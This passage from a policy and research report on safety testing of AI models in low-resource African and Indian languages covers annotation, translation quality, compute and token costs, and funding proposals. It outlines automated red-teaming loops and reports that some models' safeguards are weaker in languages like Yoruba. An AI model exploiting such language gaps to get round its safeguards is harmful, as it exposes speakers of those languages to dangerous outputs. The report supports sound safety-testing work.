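3. People label the responses that the classifier is least sure about.
4. The team retrains the classifier and repeats.

If the classifier rates three responses as 2%, 48% and 97% likely to be harmful, the annotator reads the second. This method also needs some initial labels, because an untrained classifier's uncertainty estimates aren't useful. Marivate recommends both methods but gives no figures for how much annotation they save.

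Active learning has two further problems in safety testing. The labelled responses are deliberately unrepresentative, so a team can't calculate an attack success rate directly from them. Annotators also never see the responses that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. Labelling a random sample as well addresses both problems but reduces the amount of labelling saved.

### Translated data or native data

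Peppin and colleagues say they learned from building Aya that, for rare languages, the benefit of extra data outweighs the flaws of translation. They acknowledge that others in the field consider translations too poor to use. In *AlbanianLLMSafety*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026) argue for prompts written originally in the target language, at least for tests. They say translated English prompts don't fit the local culture and miss the harms that matter there. They built a set of 2,951 prompts written in Albanian, covering 11 kinds of harm.

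The disagreement is smaller when training data and test data are considered separately. A model can often learn a pattern despite a bad training example, because it sees thousands of others, but a bad test prompt directly affects the score. At Cohere, Üstün and colleagues trained Aya in languages where the quality of the translations was doubtful but didn't test it in those languages, and Peppin and colleagues want people to correct the translations in widely used test sets.

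Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found problems in 11% of the translations in the set that Zhang and colleagues used. If every flawed prompt drew a harmless response, a true attack success rate of 30% would appear as about 27%, an error smaller than many of the gaps between languages. Across all the prompts, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. The English originals also had problems, since GPT-5.2 rated 14% of them harmless or mostly harmless.

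Errors like these matter more when researchers draw conclusions from a handful of prompts, or when translation is much worse than it is for Chinese, as the Igbo and Tumbuka results in *UbuntuGuard* suggest it can be.

Even a perfect translation can't test for a harm that the English set left out, and a translated prompt can lose its force in another culture. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme τ values and found that 12 referred to something foreign to the culture or came across differently there. These limits are the best argument for having native speakers write the data. They apply to training as well, since no number of translated examples will teach a model about a slur that exists only in Hausa.

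There is less evidence that local wording changes a model's behaviour. Oppong and colleagues compared literal translations with versions that native speakers had adapted to the local culture. The average probability that a model would begin with a standard refusal was 1.05% for the literal prompts and 1.15% for the adapted ones. These small models almost never refused the literal prompts, so better wording could do little to reduce refusals. It might matter more for a model that refuses most literal translations.

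Natively written prompts also have limitations. The Albanian prompts are in the standard written language, and Zaghouani and colleagues warn that they may miss harmful slang and dialect. The English versions are unchecked machine translations, so comparing Albanian and English results would again depend on translation quality, this time from Albanian into English.

When only a few speakers are available, it probably makes sense for them to write prompts about local harms and correct the test set, while machines produce most of the training data. Several of the projects already work roughly this way. Aakanksha and colleagues, for example, generated their safety examples from prompts native speakers had written for the Aya red-teaming set. Focusing on local harms may have a further benefit, since *Translating Safety* reports that training on them also made models better at avoiding global ones.

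### What stronger models change

Better models make most of these methods more useful. A model that writes good Hausa can draft translations, estimate which responses need a human reader and, if the provider allows it, serve as the teacher model for distillation.

Transfer also seems to be improving in the strongest models, since the best one that Azime and colleagues tested did almost as well in ten African languages as in English. The four transfer studies don't include the leading models of late 2026, so the gaps they report may be out of date for people who use those models. The studies are more relevant to people who run small open models on their own hardware, because the gap in those models was still large and compression can weaken their safeguards further.

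For the strongest models, the need for native speakers may shift from training to testing. If a model refuses nearly every translated prompt, the test is too easy to be informative. Finding the model's remaining weaknesses in Hausa will take harder prompts, including ones about local harms, and fluent speakers are best placed to write them.

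## Access to computing power

Most ways of saving annotators' time, such as machine translation and automated grading, rely on a model that someone has to pay to run. A researcher and a company may both say they lack compute, but building a chat model takes many millions of times more compute than sending it 400 prompts.

### Four uses of compute

Querying a hosted model requires the least hardware. The provider runs the model on its own processors and charges by the token, so a team needs only a laptop, an internet connection and a way to pay.

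To run an open model itself, a team needs a graphics processor (GPU) with enough memory to hold the model:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers usually release models with two bytes per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 GB of memory and one with 70 billion needs about 140 GB. The H100, a data-centre processor made by Nvidia, has 80 GB, so the larger model needs two of them. Conversations take up additional memory, about 1 GB for every 8,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. The free version of Google Colab, a service that provides processors over the internet, usually offers one with only about 16 GB, which is too little for the smaller model and a conversation. Storing each parameter in 4 bits shrinks that model to about 4 GB, but researchers are then testing a compressed copy, whose safeguards may be weaker than the original's.

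Automated red-teaming uses several models. One writes an attack, the target model responds, and a third grades the response so that the first can try again. With 400 prompts and 20 attempts at each, a team makes 24,000 model calls instead of 400. The attacking model also has to write good Yoruba and produce attacks when asked. If commercial providers block that use, the team has to run an open model.

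Retraining a model for safety takes much more memory, because the training software stores several other numbers for each parameter, such as the direction in which to change it. The usual total is about 16 bytes per parameter:

| Model size | To run at 16 bits | To run at 4 bits | To retrain in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 4 GB | 128 GB |
| 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | 35 GB | 1,120 GB |

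Low-rank adaptation, a popular fine-tuning method, freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of new ones. This reduces the memory needed for training nearly to the amount needed to run the model.

The processing time for safety training can be surprisingly short. A common rule of thumb is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 safety examples, or about 40 million tokens, takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 GPU running at a realistic speed could do that in under an hour and a half. Failed runs and experiments would multiply the time, but the total would still be small. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens, 375,000 times as many.

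Some of the strongest complaints about compute come from people who build models. Lelapa AI, a South African company that makes language tools for African markets, writes that a lack of local compute limits how fast it can train, iterate and deploy. Its account is good evidence about building models, but is little help in judging whether a small team can afford to test them.

### Why some languages take more tokens

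A tokenizer is the software that cuts text into tokens. To build one, developers usually start from single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merge the pair that occurs most often in a large sample. Most of the sample is English, so common English words become single tokens, while words in languages that are rarer in the sample stay split into several. Some scripts also need more bytes per character. An Amharic character takes three bytes, compared with one for an English letter. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, but a vowel with a dot below and a tone mark can take five.

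The effect on prices became well known in 2023 through *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, a study of 22 languages led by Orevaoghene Ahia, who also led the 2021 translation study. According to *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026), the 2023 study showed that speakers of heavily fragmented languages pay more for the same service and fill a model's fixed context window sooner.

Newer tokenizers have reduced the difference but not removed it. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The table gives the token premium, which is the number of tokens in a language divided by the number in English:

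| Language | OpenAI, 2023 tokenizer | OpenAI, 2024 tokenizer | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.42 | 1.97 |
| Igbo | 2.70 | 1.75 | 2.60 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.18 |
| Hausa | 2.96 | 2.15 | 2.85 |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 3.14 | 4.49 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 | 7.69 |

OpenAI also used the 2024 tokenizer for GPT-5. Câmara founded a company that sells an alternative to these models, but anyone can repeat the counts with public software.

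The premium also depends on the text. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) reports a premium of 2.37 for Yoruba on the same OpenAI tokenizer, using machine-translated programming lessons that kept some terms in English. Somide reports 1.85, but that figure compares tokens per word, and languages differ in how many words it takes to say the same thing. Yoruba tends to use many short words, so a per-word measure probably understates its premium. For Zulu, whose words each carry a lot of meaning, Somide's figure is higher than Câmara's, at 2.26 against 1.62. The ratio for whole texts is therefore the better one for budgeting a test.

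The size of the token premium depends on the tokenizer as well as the script. In Somide's measurements, Google's Gemma 4 needed about a third as many tokens as GPT-5 for the same Amharic text. Differences between tokenizers can be even larger for Indian languages. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, found that Santali, written in its own Ol Chiki script, took 13.7 times as many tokens as English on OpenAI's tokenizer and 1.8 times as many on one from the Indian company Sarvam.

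Someone building a chatbot can choose a model with a better tokenizer, but safety testers usually can't, because they need to test the models people use. For example, testing Gemma doesn't show whether people in Addis Ababa who use GPT-5 are safe.

Running a model locally avoids per-token charges, but Roy and colleagues point out that the extra tokens still take up memory and time. A conversation of 8,000 tokens in English would take about 36,000 in Yoruba at a premium of 4.5, which is typical of the open models that Câmara measured. In Llama 3.1 8B, that would need nearly 5 GB of working memory instead of 1 GB. Roy and colleagues also found much higher premiums for Bengali in open models than in OpenAI's, at about 4.5 against 1.56, but they tested older models. Somide found that the open models Gemma 4 and Llama 4 had lower average premiums for African languages than GPT-5.

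### What a small test costs

Suppose a test has 400 prompts of 60 English tokens each, and the model writes 400 tokens in reply to each. That makes 24,000 input tokens and 160,000 output tokens. On 5 November 2026, according to Arimbur and colleagues, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the English test costs

0.024 × $1.25 + 0.16 × $10 = $1.63

The cost in other languages follows from Câmara's premiums, if the model replies in the language of the prompt with the same amount of content:

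| Language | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| English | $1.63 | $0.33 |
| Hausa | $3.50 | $0.70 |
| Yoruba | $5.12 | $1.02 |
| Amharic | $11.02 | $2.20 |

The actual cost may be several times higher, because OpenAI also charges for GPT-5's hidden reasoning, and newer models may cost more. But at the $0.20 per label that *TukaBench* paid, having two people label the 400 Yoruba responses would cost $160, about 30 times as much as producing them. Even for Amharic, the token premium adds less than $10 to the cost of a test, and labelling would cost more than ten times that.

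The price of processing a document is a better basis for comparing providers than the price per token, because tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Serval (2026) found in *The Invisible Language Tax* that the tokenizer in Anthropic's latest Claude models split a set of English news articles into about 84,000 tokens, while six other tokenizers split the same articles into around 52,000 to 54,000.

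Renting processors to run an open model is also cheap at this scale. At a premium of 4.5, the 400 Yoruba responses come to 720,000 tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model on two H100s would take four hours to generate them at a fairly slow 50 tokens a second. Indian suppliers have bid to provide H100s for about 140 rupees ($1.48) an hour each. At that price, the job would cost about $12.

Costs grow much faster with automated red-teaming. In Yoruba, 20 separate attempts at each of the 400 prompts would cost about $100 for GPT-5's responses alone, or about $300 in total if the attacking and grading models each cost the same amount. If the attacker instead holds one 20-turn conversation per prompt, the team normally has to resend the whole history each turn and pay for it as input. GPT-5 would then cost about 2.3 times as much, unless the provider discounts repeated text.

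### AfroBench and the price of a large evaluation

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-documented costs of testing models in African languages. A revised version of the paper reports spending about $2,500 each on access to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, plus $1,200 on a platform that hosts open models. The researchers say these costs limited which models they could test and how thoroughly.

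AfroBench, which Peppin and colleagues cited when they argued that merely evaluating a model is a huge resource challenge in Africa, is far larger than a typical safety test. It covers 64 African languages and 22 datasets, which together contain about 385,000 test items. If the researchers ran every item with at least three wordings of the instructions, as they describe, each model answered more than a million requests, at a cost of less than a quarter of a cent per request. The bill was large because there were so many requests, so it is weak evidence that a test with 400 prompts is unaffordable.

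Software can also grade models' answers on AfroBench, so model access is a much larger share of its running costs than it would be in a safety test with human graders.

The cost did affect how Ojo and colleagues keep their results up to date. They made a cheaper version, AfroBench-Lite, with 14 African languages and seven datasets, and added newer models such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 to that version. Speakers of the other 50 languages have less current information about which model works best. Updating a safety benchmark for every new model would involve the same choice between lower cost and wider language coverage.

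### Who has processors in Africa

Few people who work on AI in Africa have processors of their own. *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), published by the United Nations Development Programme, divides the users of Zindi, an African platform for data-science competitions, into three groups. About 1% have good access to computing power, another 4% pay for cloud processors, and 95% rely on ordinary laptops or the free version of Google Colab.

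The 95% figure does not measure how many researchers are held back. Zindi's users include many students, who may not need more than Colab. But the headline's 5% may be too high, because most people in the paying group can afford only about $1,000 a month.

Tsado and Lee write that $1,000 a month buys roughly two hours a day on an A100, an older Nvidia processor. That implies a price of about $17 an hour, about eleven times the Indian bid for a newer H100. They may have meant a server with several processors. At the Indian price, $1,000 a month would run one H100 for about 22 hours a day, which is plenty for testing models but not enough to build a large one.

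*Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa* (Korir, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) is a newer survey that covers institutions instead of individuals. It drew 118 responses from 28 countries between March and April 2026, of which 67 were complete and consistent and were kept for analysis. The institutions' average readiness was 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 3. The weakest areas included ordinary computing, software and internet connections as well as AI processors. Institutions that wanted to buy processors reported import restrictions, high prices and slow administration, and many that already had processors lacked people who could run them.

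The institutions scored themselves, and most worked on health or climate, so the survey is only a rough guide to language research. Its finding about network connections is still relevant because researchers need them to use rented processors abroad. Korir and colleagues suspect that the weak point is often the last stretch into and within the institution rather than the national network. A badly configured firewall may block a researcher's access even when the connection is nominally fast.

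Africa has under 1% of the world's GPU capacity, according to Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80*. The University of Cape Town's *AI in Africa* (2025) calls computing power the "defining chokepoint" of AI today. That seems right for training large models, but testing a hosted model doesn't require a GPU in Africa.

### India's subsidised processors

India has gone further than any African country in using public money to address the problem. Its IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.1 billion). Private companies supply the GPUs, and the government pays part of the price. The news agency IANS (2026) reported that by March 2026 the scheme had 38,231 GPUs available to startups and academics at about 65 rupees ($0.69) an hour. At that rate, the four-hour test on two H100s would cost less than $6.

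Many of those processors seem to be idle. In October, a senior official said there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government planned to let suppliers sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. It was still adding another 10,000 processors and had promised to buy five years' worth of time on them.

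Official figures also suggest that use is low. In August, a minister told parliament that the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million hours of processor time (*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, 2026). That is only about ten days of continuous use for each of the 38,231 processors. The total may leave out some of the time given to the mission's 20 large model-building projects, so actual use could be much higher.

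Two weeks after the official's remark, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian companies were struggling to secure chips, memory and power. Both accounts could be true, because a company that needs thousands of the newest processors for months gains little from spare time on a mixture of older ones, and some companies may not want to go through a government application. Either way, the total number of processors in a country is a poor measure of how easily a particular team can use them.

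Of the 190 projects the scheme had approved by March, 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to startups and small businesses, and only 27 to academics and researchers. Academics can apply, so a university group testing models in Santali would seem to qualify. But the government reports projects by type of applicant, not by subject, so the figures don't show whether any of the projects concern safety.

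India's electronics and IT ministry (MeitY) announced the first 18,000 processors and a national AI safety institute in the same press release, *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). An institute with access to subsidised processors could run tests in all 22 of India's officially recognised languages, though it would need speakers of each to read the results.

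### African facilities and donated credits

Africa's largest announced computing project is commercial. Africa Is a Country's *Africa and the AI race* (2025) describes plans by Cassava Technologies to install 3,000 Nvidia processors in South Africa in June 2025, followed by 7,000 in Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and Egypt. The World Economic Forum gives a planned total of 12,000. That would be nearly a third of the number in India's scheme, although Africa and India have similar populations. ITWeb's *Cassava, Zindi team up on African AI innovation* (2025) reports that Cassava also signed an agreement with Zindi to rent out processors, and that most of Zindi's users have none.

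These plans and agreements don't show how many processors people are using or what they pay. A rented processor in Lagos might be faster to reach than one in Frankfurt, and it would help with data that can't legally leave the country. It will help an unfunded researcher only if it costs less or she can pay in naira.

Other projects are aimed at people with less money. Qubit Hub offers free computing power, storage and datasets. UNDP's *Africa's AI Moment* describes the small computing centres that UNDP is setting up for startups, universities and creators under its timbuktoo programme. UNDP expects the centres to cut operating costs by up to $600,000 a year, though the savings depend on people using them. A university safety team would fit that description, but would compete with startups that can promise jobs and products.

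Most of the United Nations' work on African compute concerns partnerships rather than supplying processors directly. Its AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which works with the G7 countries, proposes bringing in large technology companies and helping local firms make compute more affordable, according to a United Nations report. *Bridging the new digital divide*, from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, suggests giving researchers cloud credits, donated processors and laptops.

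Credits from AI developers are probably the most useful of these for a small safety test, because they pay for what the team needs. Some African-language research already gets them. In AfroBench, Ojo and colleagues thank OpenAI for credits from its researcher access programme, Google for cloud credits and Microsoft for funding. It isn't clear how much these were worth or whether they covered part of the $6,200 bill. Several of the researchers worked at universities in Canada and Britain, which may have made it easier to apply.

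Credits from an AI developer create a conflict of interest in safety research because the company is funding tests of its own models. It could turn down a project that might embarrass it or decline to renew the credits afterwards. Credits also can't be used to pay annotators. A team with credits from only one developer may test only that developer's models and leave out others, including the one people in its community use.

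### Are people the tighter limit?

*Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) argues against spending on compute. Sahdev compares processors to a stove and data to ingredients, and objects that India spends over 40% of its AI budget on processors. Sahdev argues that competition between chip makers will lower the price of computing whether or not India subsidises it, and that processors bought today will be obsolete within a few years. But nobody, in Sahdev's view, will produce data in India's smaller languages unless someone pays for it.

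This argument is largely right for a small safety test. Hosted models cost only a few dollars to query, and India has more processors than people want to use, but neither makes it easier to find a second Telugu annotator. Korir and colleagues likewise argue that new hardware brings much less benefit without people who can run it, although their survey measured what institutions have, not what they would achieve with more.

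Even as prices fall, larger projects can remain too expensive for some groups, because researchers keep finding uses for more compute. Agents, for example, take many steps to complete a task, and each step uses tokens. Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million responses to compare safeguards across ten languages. Generating that many 400-token responses at GPT-5's price would cost at least $7,600, excluding any token premium and the cost of grading. Few groups in Kano or Yaoundé could afford to repeat the study, even if they found enough annotators.

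The team that tested Yoruba and Pidgin named the cost of model access as a limit, which is harder to explain. At the prompt and response lengths assumed above, its 7,200 responses would have cost only about $61 even if all six models had cost as much as GPT-5. The team may have wanted to test much more expensive models or to repeat each prompt. It also lacked processors to run larger open models, which is a separate problem if nobody on the team can rent the processors.

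Or it may have had no money for this purpose. A $61 bill is small for a university in California, but a student in Cameroon may have to pay it personally. Providers charge in dollars, so exchange rates can change the local cost halfway through a project. By Somide's figures, a dollar cost about 900 naira in January 2024 and 1,360 in June 2026, so the same test became 51% more expensive in naira with no change in its dollar price.

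A researcher who can't pay a $61 compute bill does lack access to compute, but building a new data centre is an expensive way to help. The same researcher would also struggle to pay the $864 that labelling a sample of the responses might cost.

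## Proposals for funding, disclosure and shared infrastructure

Governments and companies now announce funding for AI in poorer countries that far exceeds the cost of a small safety test. The harder problem is getting some of that money to people who test models in low-resource languages. Proposals for doing so differ on who should pay and whether developers' participation should be voluntary.

### A list for policymakers

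Peppin and colleagues address their recommendations to governments and research funders. They call for open test sets in more languages, some translated from existing sets and some written for one language, and lasting support for the people who label data. They also want multilingual safety researchers to have more computing power, especially in regions where it is hard to get. They say developers should report which languages a model serves and how well it performs in each.

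These recommendations address both limited data and limited compute, but they are not binding and include no figures. The paper also lists them twice, with differences. The list near the front includes funding for "long-term annotation efforts in endangered languages", while the one at the end includes only a recommendation that governments enable annotators from diverse backgrounds to take part. Endangered languages are an odd target for safety funding, because a fund limited to them would cover Cherokee but exclude Hausa and Yoruba, which have tens of millions of speakers.

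Disclosure would cost the least, though it has a loophole. If developers have to test only the languages they claim to support, they can avoid the work by claiming fewer. Peppin and colleagues point out that Mistral claims to support only a handful of languages, yet speakers of many others rely on its models. Publishing which languages people actually use would make the loophole harder to exploit. For example, a company whose model answers a million Hausa messages a month would struggle to justify not testing it in Hausa.

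Cohere, where all the paper's authors work, would benefit from free test sets and publicly funded research, and it would probably compare well with its rivals if every developer had to disclose which languages it covers. The paper doesn't recommend that developers pay annotators or test a model before release. Cohere knows more than most about collecting this kind of data, so its advice is useful, but a regulator might well have started with those two requirements.

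Peppin and colleagues also criticize international safety efforts for barely mentioning languages, citing the promises that 16 companies made in Seoul in 2024, the EU's AI Act, the network of government safety institutes, and Singapore's testing work. The criticism is unfair to Singapore, which ran a challenge in 2024 where people from nine countries tested models in regional languages.

### The New Delhi commitments

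At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, AI developers made a voluntary commitment to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports that India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced these pledges, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, on 19 February.

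The Asia Group's *India’s AI Trajectory* (2026) names 11 signatories, though there may be others: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. No Chinese company is on the list, although a small team can run Alibaba's open Qwen models on its own hardware.

The promise on languages is titled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), companies and governments will work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise that support evaluation in under-represented languages and cultural contexts". Companies keep "flexibility" over their tools and methods.

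The stated aim is effectiveness, and this wording doesn't mention safety. A company could keep its promise by checking that its model gives good farming advice in Marathi, without sending it a single harmful request. The wording also sets no number of languages or budget, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking the promise.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He complained that people in the corridors discussed dangers from child safety to loss of control, but that these never reached the official outcome.

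It is too early to call the promise broken, but there is little evidence that it has changed much. The usage statistics are due by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. The Asia Group mentions no deadline for the language tests. It expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, in which developers describe their own practices. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the non-profit Partnership on AI said it would track what companies and governments had promised at each summit and their progress.

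Some signatories announced language work around the time of the summit. Anthropic planned evaluations for India with three local organisations. TechAfrica News (2026) reported that Microsoft was expanding two sets of tests, AILuminate and Samiksha. These projects are weak evidence that the promise led anyone to do more, because the companies announced them alongside it. In July, the Frontier Model Forum cited the commitments as recognition of a need but still described multilingual testing as limited.

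Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcomed the promise but also asked for evaluators who are independent of the companies, regular publication of the results, and reports back to the communities that helped. They also wanted companies to stop threatening good-faith researchers with legal action, a protection many software firms already give people who look for security flaws.

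That protection would cost almost nothing. It would help small teams that may be breaking a provider's terms when they send hundreds of harmful prompts to a commercial model, a problem that more data or compute can't solve. Some companies give approved researchers special access, but Bhatia and colleagues object that this lets a company choose its own evaluators.

The summit also produced a wider declaration, which isn't binding either. Close to 90 countries and organisations endorsed it, including the United States and China. One of its results is a "Trusted AI Commons" for sharing tools and benchmarks, which could be a good place to share multilingual safety tests. Separately, 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI to do safety research suited to developing countries.

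### Secret tests and scarce experts

The Frontier Model Forum's July brief concerns the most dangerous uses of AI: cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For these, the forum wants testers to measure "uplift", meaning how much further someone gets with the model than without it. A refusal rate doesn't measure this. Testers need a baseline, such as what a person could find by searching the web in the same language.

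The choice of baseline could change the result substantially. If the web has little technical material in Hausa, a mediocre answer in Hausa may help someone more than a better answer would help an English speaker, who could have found the information online. But many Hausa speakers also read English, and for them the English baseline is the right one.

These tests need people who know both the language and the science. Suppose one speaker in 100,000 has the right expertise and one in ten of those would do the work. A language with 50 million speakers would have 50 candidates, and a language with a million would have one. Cherokee would almost certainly have none. Better pay might raise the share who agree, but it can't quickly increase the number of virologists who speak a small language.

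The need for secrecy further reduces the number of native-speaking experts who can help with testing. Export laws may limit who can see the prompts, and each additional translator or translation service could leak them. The forum therefore wants shared test infrastructure with controlled access. It suggests that government safety institutes bring the experts together and provide secure systems, and it calls for investment in training more experts.

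The forum's members build the models, and its brief includes no budget or timetable. The institutes are publicly funded, so relying on them would shift some of the cost of testing from developers to taxpayers. It could also leave some languages untested. Kenya is the only African member of the institutes' network, so another country's institute would have to take on Hausa, as Canada took on Telugu in the joint test.

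Peppin and colleagues want open test sets and the forum wants private ones, but they are mostly talking about different harms. Publishing a prompt about fraud in Hausa does little damage, while publishing one with details of a pathogen might do a lot. The choice is harder for a test set that looks harmless but becomes useless once models have trained on it. The forum notes that this can happen indirectly, because a model trained on the English original has in effect been trained on the translation. It proposes keeping some prompts private and replacing them regularly, which means paying native speakers repeatedly.

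### Many languages or a few?

With more than 7,000 languages in the world, the forum proposes testing them in tiers:

- a set of high-priority languages would get full testing capability
- additional languages would get a basic version
- low-resource languages would get a minimum safety floor and targeted research money

The forum would choose the top tier of languages by number of speakers, the presence of dangerous groups, variety of scripts and language families, and available resources. Hausa would score well on number of speakers but badly on resources, so the last criterion could exclude it from the top tier even though its lack of resources is why it needs help. The forum wants broader coverage for jailbreaks because an attacker can use any language, however few people speak it.

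Covering many languages thinly saves less than one might expect. Take the hypothetical Hausa test of four models, with 60 hours for recruiting and training, 40 hours for labelling and, at five minutes a prompt, 25 hours for correcting translations. A budget of 1,000 hours then goes this far, leaving out the work that all the languages share:

| | 300 prompts | 30 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per language | 125 | 66.5 |
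| Languages covered | 8 | 15 |
| Margin of error on an attack success rate of 30% | ±5 points | ±16 points |
| Languages covered if recruiting and training took only 10 hours | 13 | 60 |

Cutting the test by nine-tenths less than doubles the number of languages that can be tested, because each language still needs its own trained annotators. If those annotators were already in place, the same cut would more than quadruple the number. Minimum safety testing across many languages therefore depends on having annotators available, and shared guidelines and software would help reduce the rest of the preparation.

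Thirty prompts would still be enough to find a safeguard that had stopped working. At GPT-4o mini's refusal rates, they would have drawn about 14 refusals in English and none in Yoruba. But 30 prompts would not be enough to choose between two fairly similar models, or to cover local harms that an outsider wouldn't think of.

Marivate leans towards depth, recommending a single, carefully checked dataset that a community owns and needs. This is good advice for one research group but less useful to a government deciding what to do about 50 languages, most of which have no such group yet.

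### Understanding first, safety later?

In *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (2026), Song, Cho and colleagues, from South Korea's AI safety institute and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), propose developing models' abilities in each language in stages. They argue that models don't yet know most low-resource languages well enough for systematic safety testing. A model would first have to recognise the script and understand the language, then follow instructions, reason in context and handle uncertainty. Full safety training and monitoring would come last.

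The Yoruba results partly support this, because Qwen3 32B understood too little Yoruba for its attack success rate to be a good measure of its safeguards. But models can do harm before they are fluent, as GPT-4o mini did when it understood most of the prompts and refused almost none. If developers leave safety training until the final stage, people will use earlier versions of the model without it. It would be safer to measure comprehension and harm together from the start.

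More usefully, the proposal includes a measurable threshold for saying that a model supports a language, which would give disclosures a definite meaning. A developer might have to show, for instance, that its model understands nine in ten ordinary prompts and refuses harmful ones about as often as in English. Developers could respond by claiming to support fewer languages, so a threshold would work best alongside figures on actual use.

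UNDP's Trust and Safety Re-imagination Lab supports 17 organisations and teams, including Migrasia, which has documented how unreliable AI translation can expose migrants to exploitation. The lab helps these groups turn research into advocacy and plans for safer design. Of the programmes described here, it comes closest to dedicated support for safety work, though it is not a fund for red-teaming or annotation.

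### Making tests compulsory

In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024), Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange go further than the voluntary proposals. They tested five advanced models in the EU's 24 official languages and recommended mandatory assessments of what models can do in each language and how easily people can get round their safeguards. They also called for public support for multilingual AI.

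The cost would be small for a large developer. At 125 hours per language, testing four models in all 24 languages would take 3,000 hours, or about $66,000 at the rate Cohere paid its translation editors. For a university group that has built a model for Maltese, the same requirement could cost more than the project, so a sensible rule would exempt small developers or require them to test only in the languages they serve.

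Compulsory testing has other risks. A company might withdraw a language to avoid testing, or pass a machine-translated test that misses local harms. But the voluntary record is poor, as Yong and colleagues' check of developers' reports showed. A law that only required companies to publish results by language would at least show which languages they had skipped.

An EU rule would apply to models used worldwide, and a developer that fixed its safeguards for Irish might improve them in other languages too, but the rule would not require anyone to check safeguards in Hausa. Schlaepfer (2026) looked to the United Nations for that in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The UN had called all its members to a meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

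Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat, wanted countries to press for language checks in the tests developers run before releasing a model. Governments could also make language testing a condition of public contracts, or let companies train on national archives and broadcasts only if the companies improve safety in the language of that material. Schlaepfer accepted that the Dialogue was not the place to negotiate such deals but saw it as a chance to form alliances.

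Public contracts look like the most practical of these ideas, because a ministry buying a chatbot for health advice already has a reason to ask whether it is safe in the patients' language. A small country may have little bargaining power alone, but countries that share a language could set common terms, as Nigeria and Niger could for Hausa. Control over archives gives less leverage if the material is already free online.

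Schlaepfer also argues that market forces are unlikely to close the language gap. The *AfriGuard* results suggest that this view is too pessimistic for the strongest models but more accurate for small, cheap ones.

### Grants for language data

The largest recent grant programme for African languages is probably LINGUA Africa. The Kenya-based Masakhane African Languages Hub runs it with Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google's charity. In February 2026, TechAfrica News reported its value as $5.5 million. In May, *Microsoft, Partners Launch $1 Million+ ‘LINGUA Africa Open Call’ Initiative* (Aimuengheuwa, 2026) reported over $1 million for the open call, which may be only part of the programme.

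Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that the programme received more than 800 applications from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa. About one in 31 succeeded. The organisers announced the 26 winners in August at a conference in Lagos. The average grant would be about $38,000 if the winners shared $1 million, and about $212,000 if they shared $5.5 million.

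The Masakhane African Languages Hub earmarks none of the money for safety. Its *Announcement Successful Applicants* lists three categories: data, models or tools, and applications in particular sectors. A safety benchmark could qualify as a tool, and a health project, such as the winning AFYA-LINGUA, has good reason to check for dangerous answers. But a team that wants to red-team models in Igbo has to compete with projects that can promise a working product.

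Each project could get up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits, according to iAfrica. That split suits model training, but a small safety test needs more cash than credits because labelling is its main expense. At *TukaBench*'s rates, one maximum cash grant could pay for labelling all 7,200 of the Nigerian team's responses more than 80 times. Setting aside a few per cent of the programme for testing would therefore make a real difference.

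LINGUA Africa's $5.5 million is tiny by Microsoft's standards. Microsoft's *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (2026) says the company is on pace to invest $50 billion in AI across the Global South by the end of the decade. That is about 9,000 times LINGUA Africa's funding, part of which may come from other donors.

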